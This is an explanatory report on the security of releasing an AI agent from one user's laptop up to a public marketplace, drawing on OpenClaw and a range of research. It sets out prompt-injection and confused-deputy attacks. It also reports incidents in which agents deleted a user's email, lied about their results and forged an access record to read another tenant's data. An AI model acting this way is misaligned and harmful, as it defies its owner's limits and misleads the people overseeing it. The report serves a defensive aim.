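# Releasing an AI agent in stages, from one user's computer to a public marketplace: what safety requires at each stage

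## What an AI agent is and what changes when more people use it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and continue until the task is finished. For example, while a chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, an agent can open the invoice, check it against past orders and pay it. Many programmers build their first agent for themselves and run it on their own computer. Some later host it for colleagues, open it to the public, or list it in a store where strangers can install it. Much of an agent's safety depends on the people around it, who change from stage to stage even if the code barely changes.

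An AI agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", according to a short definition by the programmer Simon Willison that *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes. This is narrower than the older meaning of "agent", which covered anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including chess programs. The model's output determines which actions the agent takes, and in what order, while it runs. If a programmer instead fixes the sequence of model calls in advance, the result is a workflow, and a developer can test each path because the paths are in the code.

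One developer might write an assistant to read email, pay invoices and keep notes about suppliers. The assistant has access to a mailbox, a bank account and a file of notes, and the developer wants it to pay invoices without asking about each one.

### The loop and the parts around it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, describes the loop as three repeating steps: plan, act, observe. Suppose the invoice assistant gets an email with a bill for €1,400. The model receives the email and its standing instructions, and requests a lookup of the supplier in the notes. The surrounding software does the lookup and returns the result as text. The notes give €900 as the usual monthly bill, so the model requests a search of older emails for a price rise. The search finds one. The model then requests the payment,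 receives the bank's confirmation and adds the new price to the notes. Reid and colleagues use "plan" loosely, for output that people would call planning if a person had produced it, without implying understanding or intent.

The model only produces text. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far, and it cannot move money or send email. A program called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as input. Some writers use "harness" for everything except the model, while Reid and colleagues use it only for the part that drives this loop and call the rest the scaffold. A developer can also put an approval checkpoint in the harness, such as a rule that holds any payment above €500 until the owner confirms it.

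A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending an email or running a command. Developers can write tools themselves or connect the agent to an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, by the AI company Anthropic, presents the standard as a replacement for the custom connection that every new data source used to need.

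Skills are packages that give an agent a new ability. In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, the agent reads and follows the full instructions, and may run the scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format, and the company made it an open standard two months later, so one skill can now work in many companies' agents. Anyone who installs a skill lets its author write part of the agent's instructions.

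*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into short-term memory, which is the text the model currently has in front of it, and longer-term storage in files or databases. Persistent memory means notes that the agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. It saves the invoice assistant from relearning every supplier each month, but a wrong account number in the notes can misdirect next month's payment, long after the email that caused the error has left short-term memory.

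None of these parts makes the agent dependable. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries warn that an agent may respond to identical-looking prompts with different actions, so one successful test run is little evidence that it will work the next time. Reid and colleagues add that agents do best in software engineering, where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. Paying bills has no such built-in check. A payment to the wrong supplier still goes through, and the mistake may stay hidden until somebody complains.

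This report distinguishes three roles. The developer builds the agent. The operator runs a copy of it and controls its settings and credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to other accounts). The model provider trains or serves the language model that the agent uses. On a laptop, the developer is usually also the operator, which is one reason agents seem simpler there than they are.

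### Prompt injection and trust boundaries

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the applicant, and the model complies.

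David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes prompt injection to how language models work. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into ordinary web forms. Programmers can fix that weakness because a database engine can keep commands and data strictly separate, but a language model receives both as one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can train models to prioritize the real instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for attacks. Each of these makes attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that any of them will ever fix the problem completely. This argument is based on the design of the models and doesn't include a rate at which attacks succeed. It is still a sensible basis for planning, because a successful injection can do as much damage as handing the attacker the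 agent's tools.

David C therefore favours limits in ordinary code over attempts to keep bad text out. He also passes on the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. The invoice assistant breaks this rule because its job requires it to read mail from outsiders and make payments.

A trust boundary is the line around the people and programs that may share the same authority and data. Two business partners who would trust each other with the firm's bank password can be inside one boundary and share an agent that uses the account. If they also let an intern message the agent, the intern can access the bank account through it without being given the password.

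OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It usually runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A central program called the gateway receives the messages and passes them to the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each gateway supports one trust boundary, and everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the permissions those tools have. The developers add that most failures happen without a clever exploit, when "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

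### Four stages of release

An agent's audience can grow in four stages, and the invoice assistant goes through all of them.

- Local stage: one user runs the agent on their own machine. The developer starts the invoice assistant on a laptop and connects it to a personal mailbox and bank account.
- Shared stage: several people who know each other use the agent on a hosted service. The developer moves the assistant to a server, where five colleagues connect their mailboxes and it pays from the firm's account.
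- Public stage: anyone who signs up can use the agent. Businesses that the developer has never met connect their own mail and bank accounts to the assistant.
- Marketplace stage: a store distributes the agent beside other people's agents and add-ons. Other firms install copies of the assistant, extend them with skills from unknown authors and let them correspond with their suppliers' agents.

Real products don't always follow these stages in order. OpenClaw began as a single agent at Steinberger's home, and about six months later the project counted 4.5 million new agents a week. Other people tried to skip stages with it. Willison (2026) noted that by February 2026 the buyer of the domain ai.com was advertising a version for people without technical skills, but he suspected it was vaporware because visitors could so far only reserve a name. Stages can also combine. Someone who runs OpenClaw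 alone on a laptop takes on a marketplace's risks at the local stage by installing skills from ClawHub, its public skill store. The order can also reverse, as when a company buys an agent from a store and then runs it as a shared agent for its own staff.

Software has long been released in steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend the same for agents, with operators expanding an agent's access and autonomy as they learn its limits and reducing them after failures. Those steps set what the agent may do, whereas the four stages in this report describe who can interact with it, and the two can change separately. An agent becomes more dangerous when it moves from a laptop to a public website, even if its tools stay the same.

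Many companies seem to give an agent less freedom as its audience grows. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, found that broad-scope agents were mostly used by companies' own staff, for tasks where a person or a program can check the output. Customer-facing agents had narrow tasks, such as pulling figures out of submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. Consumer agents like OpenClaw, by contrast, combine wide scope with high autonomy, and no risk department has to approve them first.

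### Five questions to ask at each stage

Reid and colleagues set out three tiers of governance for agents that deal with one another, and argue that each boundary an agent crosses changes what governing it requires. For a single agent, five questions cover most of the change: who can instruct it, whose data and credentials it holds, who can change it, whom it can harm, and who can stop it.

An operator has to ask these questions again each time the agent moves to a new stage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners show the risk of asking only once with an invented case similar to the invoice assistant. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents start to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's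 access, rewrites contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity.

The table gives typical answers. A particular product can differ, and any cell that its operator cannot fill in is a reason to wait.

| Stage | Who can instruct it | Whose data and credentials it holds | Who can change it | Whom it can harm | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
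| Local | The user, and through injection anyone whose text it reads | The user's, plus whatever others have sent the user | The user, the authors of installed skills, and the model provider | The user and the user's contacts | The user |
| Shared | Every member who can message it, and outsiders through injection | Several members' accounts and the group's joint ones | The host operator and anyone who can edit the settings | Members, through each other's requests, and their contacts | The host operator; members can withdraw their own credentials |
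| Public | Anyone who signs up, hostile users included, and outsiders through injection | Those of many customers who do not know each other | The operator, whose updates can reach every customer at once | Any customer, and people who never signed up | The operator, for everyone; customers, for their own accounts |
| Marketplace | Each buyer and the buyer's users; other agents through their messages | Each buyer's, often on machines the developer never sees | The developer, each buyer, and the authors of add-ons | Buyers, their customers, and the owners of other agents | Each buyer, for one copy; the store can end new installs |

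Even on a laptop, "only me" is rarely a full answer to the first question, because an assistant that reads email takes in text from anyone who knows the address. From the shared stage on, several people also have the right to give the assistant orders, so the operator can no longer treat every request from someone else as an attack. Separate chats do not determine who may ask for what. In OpenClaw, the gateway uses a session's label to route messages, not to grant or deny authority.

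Once someone else hosts the agent, users' data and credentials need protection from both other users and the host. For users who do not trust each other, OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* prescribes a complete separate copy for each tenant, with its own gateway, stored data and credentials. A tenant is a user or organisation whose data and authority the host must keep apart from the others'. Separate copies protect tenants from one another but not from the host, whose administrator can read the stored data, see keys in the configuration and replace the software. If a small firm moves its invoice assistant to such a service, the host could, in principle, read the firm's mail and alter the program that pays its bills.

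People can change an agent's behaviour without access to its source code. OpenClaw's developers advise treating anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator. A new skill, a new model from the provider or a line in persistent memory also changes the agent's behaviour. A colleague who can write to the supplier notes can influence where the money goes next month.

The number of people an agent can harm grows faster than its number of users. From the first day, an unpaid bill can hurt a supplier who has never heard of the agent. Wider use also makes simultaneous failures possible. Reid and colleagues point out that copies of one agent share its flaws, so a single fault can produce the same failure everywhere at once. Human errors are less likely to coincide in this way, since twenty clerks at a firm are unlikely to all misread the same invoice on the same morning.

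An agent is easiest to stop on a laptop, where the user can close the program. But the user has to be watching, and because agents act quickly, a failure can spread before a person steps in. On a hosted service, the operator can shut the agent down. In a marketplace, there may be nobody who can stop every copy, because removing a listing from the store does not shut down copies that buyers have already installed. At every stage, account holders can cancel the agent's credentials at the bank or the mail provider, regardless of who runs the software, but this does not reverse payments that have already gone out.

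## Running the agent locally for one user

At the local stage, one person decides which tools the agent gets, which credentials it holds, where it runs, which actions need approval, and what they can later inspect or undo. Looser settings save time on every task but increase the damage a single bad step can do. Even on a laptop, the agent can empty a mailbox or send a payment to a fraudster.

### Which tools to grant

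The invoice assistant has to read mail and make payments, and payments require more caution. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, similarly classified 177,436 tools from public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026, by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of all tool use over those sixteen months.

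Stein estimated use from download counts for 3,854 servers. A download doesn't prove that an agent ever called the tool, and 90% of downloads were for software-related servers, so the figures mainly show what programmers equip their agents to do. Most action tools were for medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a whole browser or computer. A narrow tool does one job, such as paying a supplier on a fixed list. If the assistant instead pays through a browser with an open bank session, it may also be able to raise the transfer limit or add a payee. The browser appeals to developers because it works with any bank and they don't have to write anything. With the narrow tool, the developer can at least list everything the assistant can do with the money.

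Reading tools carry risk because they bring in outside text that can contain a prompt injection. Some can also leak data, since the address in a web page request can include private text. OpenClaw's documentation suggests having a separate agent without tools read untrusted pages and pass a summary to the main agent. This makes an attack harder, though a malicious instruction could still survive in the summary. The documentation also advises owners to start with the least access that works. Its hardened baseline allows messaging tools but blocks file access, commands and automation until the owner turns them back on.

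### Which credentials to lend

Giving the agent the owner's logins is easy, but it lets the agent reach everything the owner can, and the owner's bank may have no way to tell the agent's actions from the owner's. Jin and colleagues warn that browser tasks can expose logged-in sessions. An agent that uses the owner's everyday browser can act on every site where the owner is still logged in, even without the passwords.

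For agents that a company team shares, OpenClaw's developers recommend using a dedicated browser profile and dedicated accounts, and keeping personal Apple, Google and password-manager accounts out of the agent's reach. The same separation helps a single user. The invoice assistant could have its own mailbox for suppliers' bills and its own bank account holding one month's money. If that account has no overdraft, a wrong payment can't exceed its balance. But the new mailbox would lack the older emails, where the assistant found the supplier's price rise.

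Credentials also need safe storage. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, has a new store for secrets but does not encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Register. Any program that can read the owner's files, including any command the agent runs, may therefore be able to read the secrets too.

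### Where the agent runs

An agent that runs under the owner's account can change any file the owner can. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", which on the command line also stands for the user's home directory. The agent's command did not mark "~" as an ordinary name, so it deleted the home directory. In another, a command with faulty quotation marks wiped an entire drive.

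Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. People are more likely to post about disasters than about sessions where nothing went wrong, so the study is useful for learning how agents destroy files but unreliable for estimating how often they do it.

A container is a closed-off environment in which programs can access only the folders the owner shares. Inside one, the "~" command would normally have deleted a disposable home directory. Containers can also limit where data goes. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends starting with a short list of internet addresses the agent may contact and extending it as each project requires.

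But containers interfere with the agent's work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox, the general term for such restrictions, was a poor fit for the task. Some sandboxes blocked tests or builds. The harness then prompted users to rerun the command without protection, and repeated prompts led users to turn the sandbox off completely. A sandbox also does little to protect the files the agent is working on, because they are inside it.

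Running the agent on a spare computer protects everything on the owner's laptop, but gives the owner a second machine to maintain. Neither a container nor a spare computer protects accounts that the agent reaches over the internet. The invoice assistant can empty the bank account from any of these places, so which credentials it has matters more here than which machine it runs on.

In OpenClaw, sandboxing is off unless the owner turns it on. The owner can sandbox every session or all except the main one. With the second setting, the owner's own chat acts directly on the computer while group chats run in containers.

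### Which actions need approval

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let an OpenClaw agent manage her real inbox after the same workflow had gone well on a test inbox for weeks. She had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini to end it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

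Yue attributed the failure to the real inbox's much larger size. When a long session fills the model's short-term memory, the software compresses older text to make room, a step called context compaction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports that, according to Yue, the instruction to ask first disappeared in this step. The cause isn't certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files and said she might have missed one. Accounts of the damage also differ. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds were lost.

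Whatever the exact cause, "confirm before acting" was only text in the model's context. Zhong and colleagues counted 28 reports in which compaction or a similar step removed an instruction, and 38 in which the agent violated an instruction that was still present. An approval checkpoint in the harness prevents both failures because the harness holds the action until the user approves it, whatever the model outputs.

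OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five settings for commands on the owner's computer:

- Deny: no command runs.
- Allowlist: only commands on the owner's list run.
- Ask: commands on the list run, and the owner decides on the rest.
- Auto: an automatic reviewer checks commands that are not on the list before any of them reach the owner.
- Full: every command runs without a prompt.

The default setting for a single trusted operator is "full". The settings apply only to commands, so an agent that deletes mail through a mail tool needs a separate rule for that tool.

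When an agent asks permission for everything, people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure could mean only that most commands are safe, so Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

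The testers worked in a made-up environment, where they had less to lose than on their own computers. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the results, because they supported its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the environment was equally artificial throughout a session, so it cannot easily explain why refusals fell so far between the start and the end.

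People who aren't programmers also approve many of an agent's requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the prompts for those seven. They may have wanted some of the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight or $12 of travel insurance. It is harder to defend letting the agent read private messages, which 35% of this group did.

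Yan also tested standing rules. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask", which leaves the decision until the agent prompts them, and they then approved two-thirds of the resulting prompts for actions they hadn't requested. Overall, their rate of blocking such actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who had no rules and decided every time.

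Even a careful reader can miss the danger, because the approval prompt may not show it. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to build a program. The build command looks routine, but one of the program's components contains hidden code that reads the owner's secret keys. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action.

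Harnesses often let users stop approval prompts by clicking "don't ask again", but that click is weak evidence of what the user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115 more, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that the only alternative in commercial agents is often an automatic reviewer that users have little control over.

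These are reasons to limit prompts to the few points where a mistake would do serious harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that interrupt the user only when an action would reach outside the sandbox, and software that lets the user edit an action as well as accept or reject it. The invoice assistant could read and draft freely, never delete mail, and ask before any payment above €500 or to a changed account number. If the account number has changed, the prompt should show the old and new numbers side by side. Despite its doubts about prompts, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

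### What to log and what to make reversible

OpenClaw saves full session transcripts on the owner's disk, which lets the agent continue earlier conversations and the owner reconstruct what went wrong. But anyone who can read the disk can also read the transcripts, including any mail and documents the agent has processed. A sensible compromise is to keep the list of the agent's actions for a long time and delete the rest of the transcript much sooner.

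The owner should check what the agent did against a separate record, such as the bank statement for the invoice assistant, rather than rely on the agent's own account. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where they could tell how it responded to the harm. In another 11% its output was false, including invented test results in one case and made-up recovery steps in another.

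Many of these mistakes are permanent. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover the data, often because there was no backup. Another 29% took substantial work to repair. A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it too, so it should be kept on a disk or account that the agent can't write to.

Zhong and colleagues also built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a waiting area until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less. The inventors ran these tests themselves, but the idea is sound, because an agent has less need to ask beforehand about a change the user can undo.

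Some actions outside the file system can't be undone, such as sending an email or leaking a password. Approval prompts are therefore best kept for payments, messages and secrets, while backups and staged changes are enough for most files.

### How OpenClaw combines these choices

Everyone who can message an OpenClaw agent shares its authority, so the owner first has to decide who can message it. The developers therefore list identity as the first defence, followed by scope and then the model.

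Identity covers who can talk to the agent. By default, a stranger who messages it gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. Scope covers where the agent can act, including its tools, group chats and sandbox. The model comes last because the developers assume that someone will manipulate it, and they want the other defences to limit the damage.

This order explains why OpenClaw doesn't count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. The design already assumes that a web page can steer the model, and the developers have no patch for that. They do want reports of injections that also get past a login, a tool policy or a sandbox, because they can fix those failures. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports.

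It is less reassuring for someone who keeps the default settings, which let commands run on the owner's computer without approval and leave the sandbox off. There may then be nothing to stop an injection. If the owner asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail and one message contains hidden instructions, the agent could run a harmful command. The identity check doesn't help, because the request came from the owner. OpenClaw's developers say the lack of prompts is intentional, and they have a fair argument, given the evidence on approval fatigue. But the case for skipping prompts is much stronger when a sandbox or narrow tools take their place.

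Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's security adviser, says no set-up is perfectly secure and that he would not give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his business.

### Why "local" is neither private nor harmless to others

A local agent usually sends text to a model on someone else's servers. OpenClaw's default model was Anthropic's Claude Opus as of May 2026, according to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian chronicle of the project's security problems. When the invoice assistant uses such a model to read a supplier's email, the model provider also receives the email. The owner can avoid this by running a model on their own computer, but that model will usually be smaller. OpenClaw's developers warn that smaller models are generally easier to hijack with prompt injection, so switching to a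 local model can make the agent less safe unless the owner also limits which tools it can use.

The gateway can also end up on the open internet. It normally accepts connections only from the same machine, but owners who want to reach their agent from elsewhere sometimes put a reverse proxy (a program that passes on outside traffic) in front of it. Early versions of OpenClaw trusted every local connection, so when a badly configured proxy made all visitors look local, they got in without a password.

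Xakep reports that O'Reilly examined a few dozen reachable gateways by hand and found eight with no protection. Visitors to open gateways could read chats, take keys and run commands. One owner had left the codes for linking a device to their Signal account publicly visible, which would have given any visitor access to the owner's private messages.

The security company Bitsight counted 679 OpenClaw installations reachable from the public internet on January 27, 2026, and 31,674 on February 8, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. Many of these may have had a password. OpenClaw now requires a login by default, but an owner should still check from an outside network whether the gateway is reachable.

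Running the agent locally can also affect people who appear in the owner's mail and never agreed to take part. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user and came to involve others. People who never use an assistant can appear in its data, be picked up by its sensors in a shared room, or be affected by its actions. The review included only studies that identified a risk, so it can't show how common harm is.

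The invoice assistant affects suppliers in two of these ways. It stores their bank details and prices, and it can pay them late or send them a confused message in the owner's name. Some privacy laws exempt purely personal use, but suppliers can still be harmed when an exemption applies. The owner can give the agent a separate mailbox for invoices, so that it doesn't see unrelated correspondence, and can end its messages with a note that software wrote them and the owner's contact details.

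### A test before leaving the local stage

Before anyone else uses the agent, the owner should write down every assumption that holds only because the user and the operator are the same person. The owner can look for these by checking whether each tool, credential, approval rule and log would still be set up correctly if a colleague had sent the request. For the invoice assistant, the list might begin like this.

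| Assumption on the laptop | What happens when a colleague joins |
|---|---|
| Whoever gives an instruction may use every tool and credential | The colleague can pay a private bill from the owner's account |
| All notes and past conversations belong to the person asking | The agent can quote the owner's mail to the colleague; in OpenClaw, an agent outside a sandbox can by default read every session on its gateway |
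| Whoever approves a payment also bears the cost | The colleague can approve spending of the owner's money |
| Whoever reads the logs may read the mail in them | The owner can read the colleague's mail |
| Whoever changes the settings accepts the risk | The owner's new skill also changes how the agent handles the colleague's bills |
| Whoever notices a fault can stop the agent | The colleague sees a wrong payment while the owner is asleep |

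For each line, the owner needs a control that still works with two people, such as separate credentials or a stop button that both can reach. If no such control exists yet, the agent should stay on the laptop.

A list like this contains only the assumptions the owner has thought of. To find others, the owner can message the agent from a second account that should have no rights and ask it to pay a small bill or repeat something from an old email. If the agent complies with either request, it isn't ready for a second user.

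## Moving to a shared service and keeping users apart

When the developer moves the invoice assistant to a server and adds a login page, five colleagues can sign in, connect their mailboxes and ask it to make payments from the firm's account. The login identifies who is making each request, but the assistant still has one memory, one set of files and one store of credentials for everyone. It can therefore use one colleague's mail or passwords when handling another's request.

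### Why a login page is not enough

Software needs to make two checks before it releases anything private. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorisation establishes whether that person may have the item. A login page only handles authentication, so the server has to check authorisation every time the assistant opens a note, a file or an account.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes what happens without the second check. The tests used software that serves a language model to several clients and can save the state of a conversation. Each client had its own valid key, but one client could still restore another's saved state in all 200 trials. In 126 of them, the model then repeated a secret from the other client's conversation. The other 74 trials were equally unsafe, because the private state had reached the wrong client.

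Giving each user separate sessions and memory doesn't solve this either. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it helps privacy but doesn't limit what each user can make the agent do. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Trust model*, a sandboxed session can reach only itself and the sessions it started, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcript. If the owner sandboxes only the new colleague's sessions, the owner's agent can read the colleague's chats unless the owner restricts that access in the settings.

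To find out whether a team can share one gateway, the operator can ask each member whether they would give every other member all the access the agent will have. Five business partners might agree to share access to the firm's bank account but not to their own mailboxes.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that acts for one person using authority that another person gave it. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, and AI agents are especially prone to it.

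Suppose a bookkeeper uses the invoice assistant for three client firms, with one login that covers all three. The assistant looks up invoices with a tool that takes the client's name as an argument. During a task for the first client, it reads a PDF with a hidden instruction to look up the second client's invoices, and the model calls the tool with the second client's name. The server checks whether the bookkeeper may see that client's records, correctly finds that they may, and returns the records to the first client's task.

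*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) explains why this check is adequate for ordinary software but not for agents. In ordinary software, the programmer's code determines which client's name goes into the request, and an outsider can't change that name without altering the code or stealing a login. In an agent, the model generates the name, so anyone whose text the model reads can influence it. One successful injection can then reach everything the user is entitled to see.

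Their solution is to remove the client's name from the tool's arguments. The server takes the name from a signed credential instead, so the model has no argument for selecting another client. They tested this in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 of the trials, the tool still had the argument and the model had a plausible reason to look up another client's data. The model tried to do so in 26 of those 41, and the server returned the data every time.

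With the argument gone, no tool call could request another tenant's data. But the record of whose data the agent could read was writable, and in 12 of 56 trials the agent forged it to get around this restriction. The record therefore needs a signature that the agent can't forge.

The bookkeeper's credential would still cover three clients. It would be safer for the bookkeeper to choose a client at the start of each session and for the server to issue a credential for that client only.

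Many services store all users' records together and filter them by user. Mem0, a memory service for agents, works this way, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). This is cheap, but it depends on every query including the filter. With ten tools and twenty tables, there can be 200 places where a programmer might forget it. Baig and colleagues point out that a missing filter returns other people's data without causing an error. They consider it safer for the database to enforce the filter, because a query that tries to bypass it then fails, whereas a query that bypasses a filter in the application can return every user's records.

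### OpenClaw's isolation ladder

Fleet, OpenClaw's hosting tool, creates and manages the separate copies for each tenant, called cells. The documentation describes a "ladder" of three isolation levels for cells.

The first level is a hardened container, or cell, for each tenant. Every cell gets its own messaging accounts and network, and OpenClaw's Fleet removes the special system privileges that a program could use to break out. *Fleet* gives the default limits as 2 GB of memory and two processors per cell, so five colleagues with one cell each could use up to 10 GB and ten processors in total.

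The larger burden is probably the time the operator spends setting up messaging accounts for each cell, and updating and backing up each cell separately. Fleet does some of this work. Its "doctor" command audits the cells' settings, and if a new version fails to start, Fleet restores the old one. But Fleet is experimental, and its commands can change without notice.

Cells can't contact each other directly, but by default they can contact any address on the internet, so a hijacked assistant could still send its own user's mail to an attacker. The operator can limit this with firewall rules. The operator can also block all outside traffic with one of the two container programs that Fleet supports, but this would cut the assistant off from any model on someone else's servers.

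Containers can also leak data through a service they share. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that researchers used an internal software store to pass a test victim's email between the containers of two ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI has since closed this path.

The second level puts a stronger barrier around each cell. Ordinary containers on one machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. Tools such as gVisor and Kata Containers reduce this risk, as do small virtual machines, which each have their own kernel. The operator has to configure these outside Fleet, and they usually make programs somewhat slower or use more memory.

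The third level is a separate machine for each tenant, with separate administration. OpenClaw recommends this for tenants who may attack each other or who don't trust the same operator. It is the most expensive option, because somebody has to pay for, update and monitor every machine, and Fleet can't manage several machines from one place.

None of these levels protects tenants from whoever runs the machine, and moving to a separate machine only changes who that person is. A tenant who trusts nobody else has to run the machine themselves, as in the local stage. Within one firm, trusting the host may be acceptable, since the administrator can often read staff email already.

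For five colleagues, the first level is probably enough. Each could have a cell for their own mail, and all five cells could call one narrow payment tool that records who requested each payment. But the colleagues would lose their common supplier notes, so if one assistant found that a supplier had raised its prices, the other four wouldn't have that information. This makes it tempting to give the cells a shared memory.

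### Errors that spread through shared memory

A shared memory can cause errors even if every user is honest and careful. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied cross-user contamination, in which an agent reuses something that was right for one user when it serves another. (An attacker could also plant a harmful note on purpose.)

In their main example, a user asks a hospital agent how many patients there were "last year". The agent counts the previous calendar year and correctly answers 0. A second user asks the same question but specifies the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The agent stores that exchange. When a third user asks about "last year", meaning the calendar year, the agent applies the second user's definition and answers 2.

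They distinguish three types of contamination:

- Semantic: the agent adopts one user's meaning of a term. After a user of the chat service Slack said that the #general channel was only for official announcements, the agent posted another user's survey in #random, although the task was to use the channel with the most members.
- Transformation: the agent adopts one user's way of processing or presenting results. One user wanted hospital visits reported as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who asked for a count got "nonzero" instead of 1.
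- Procedural: the agent adopts one user's method. One user counted each patient only once when ranking common procedures, and the agent did the same for a later user who wanted every procedure counted.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks. They tested two kinds of agent. One worked in Slack and could see earlier conversations. The other queried two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and stored the code it had written for earlier questions. They also tested a cleaning step, in which a model rewrites each exchange before storage to remove personal preferences, or stores nothing if it can't separate them from the rest.

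| Test | Contaminated runs without cleaning | Contaminated runs with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack conversations | 57% | 6% |
| eICU, with stored code | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III, with stored code | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well for conversations because the unwanted rule existed only as text. In the hospital tests, the rule also remained in the code. One user wanted the size of a change in a patient's breathing measurements, without the plus or minus sign. The cleaning step deleted that request from the stored question but left the code, which subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. A later user who asked for the change between the first and last readings got 26 instead of −1.

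Procedural contamination was the hardest to remove. Cleaning reduced it only from 44% to 41% in MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% in eICU. A method of counting can shape the whole program, whereas a rounding rule may be a single function in the code.

The rates are better read as the chance that an unsuitable note changes the result once the agent has retrieved it, not as how often contamination happens in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would conflict with the later tasks, and in the hospital tests the agent retrieved four of only five stored notes. They also tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The type of error is still worrying because, without cleaning, 98% of the eICU failures were wrong answers that looked normal, and a user would have had little reason to check them.

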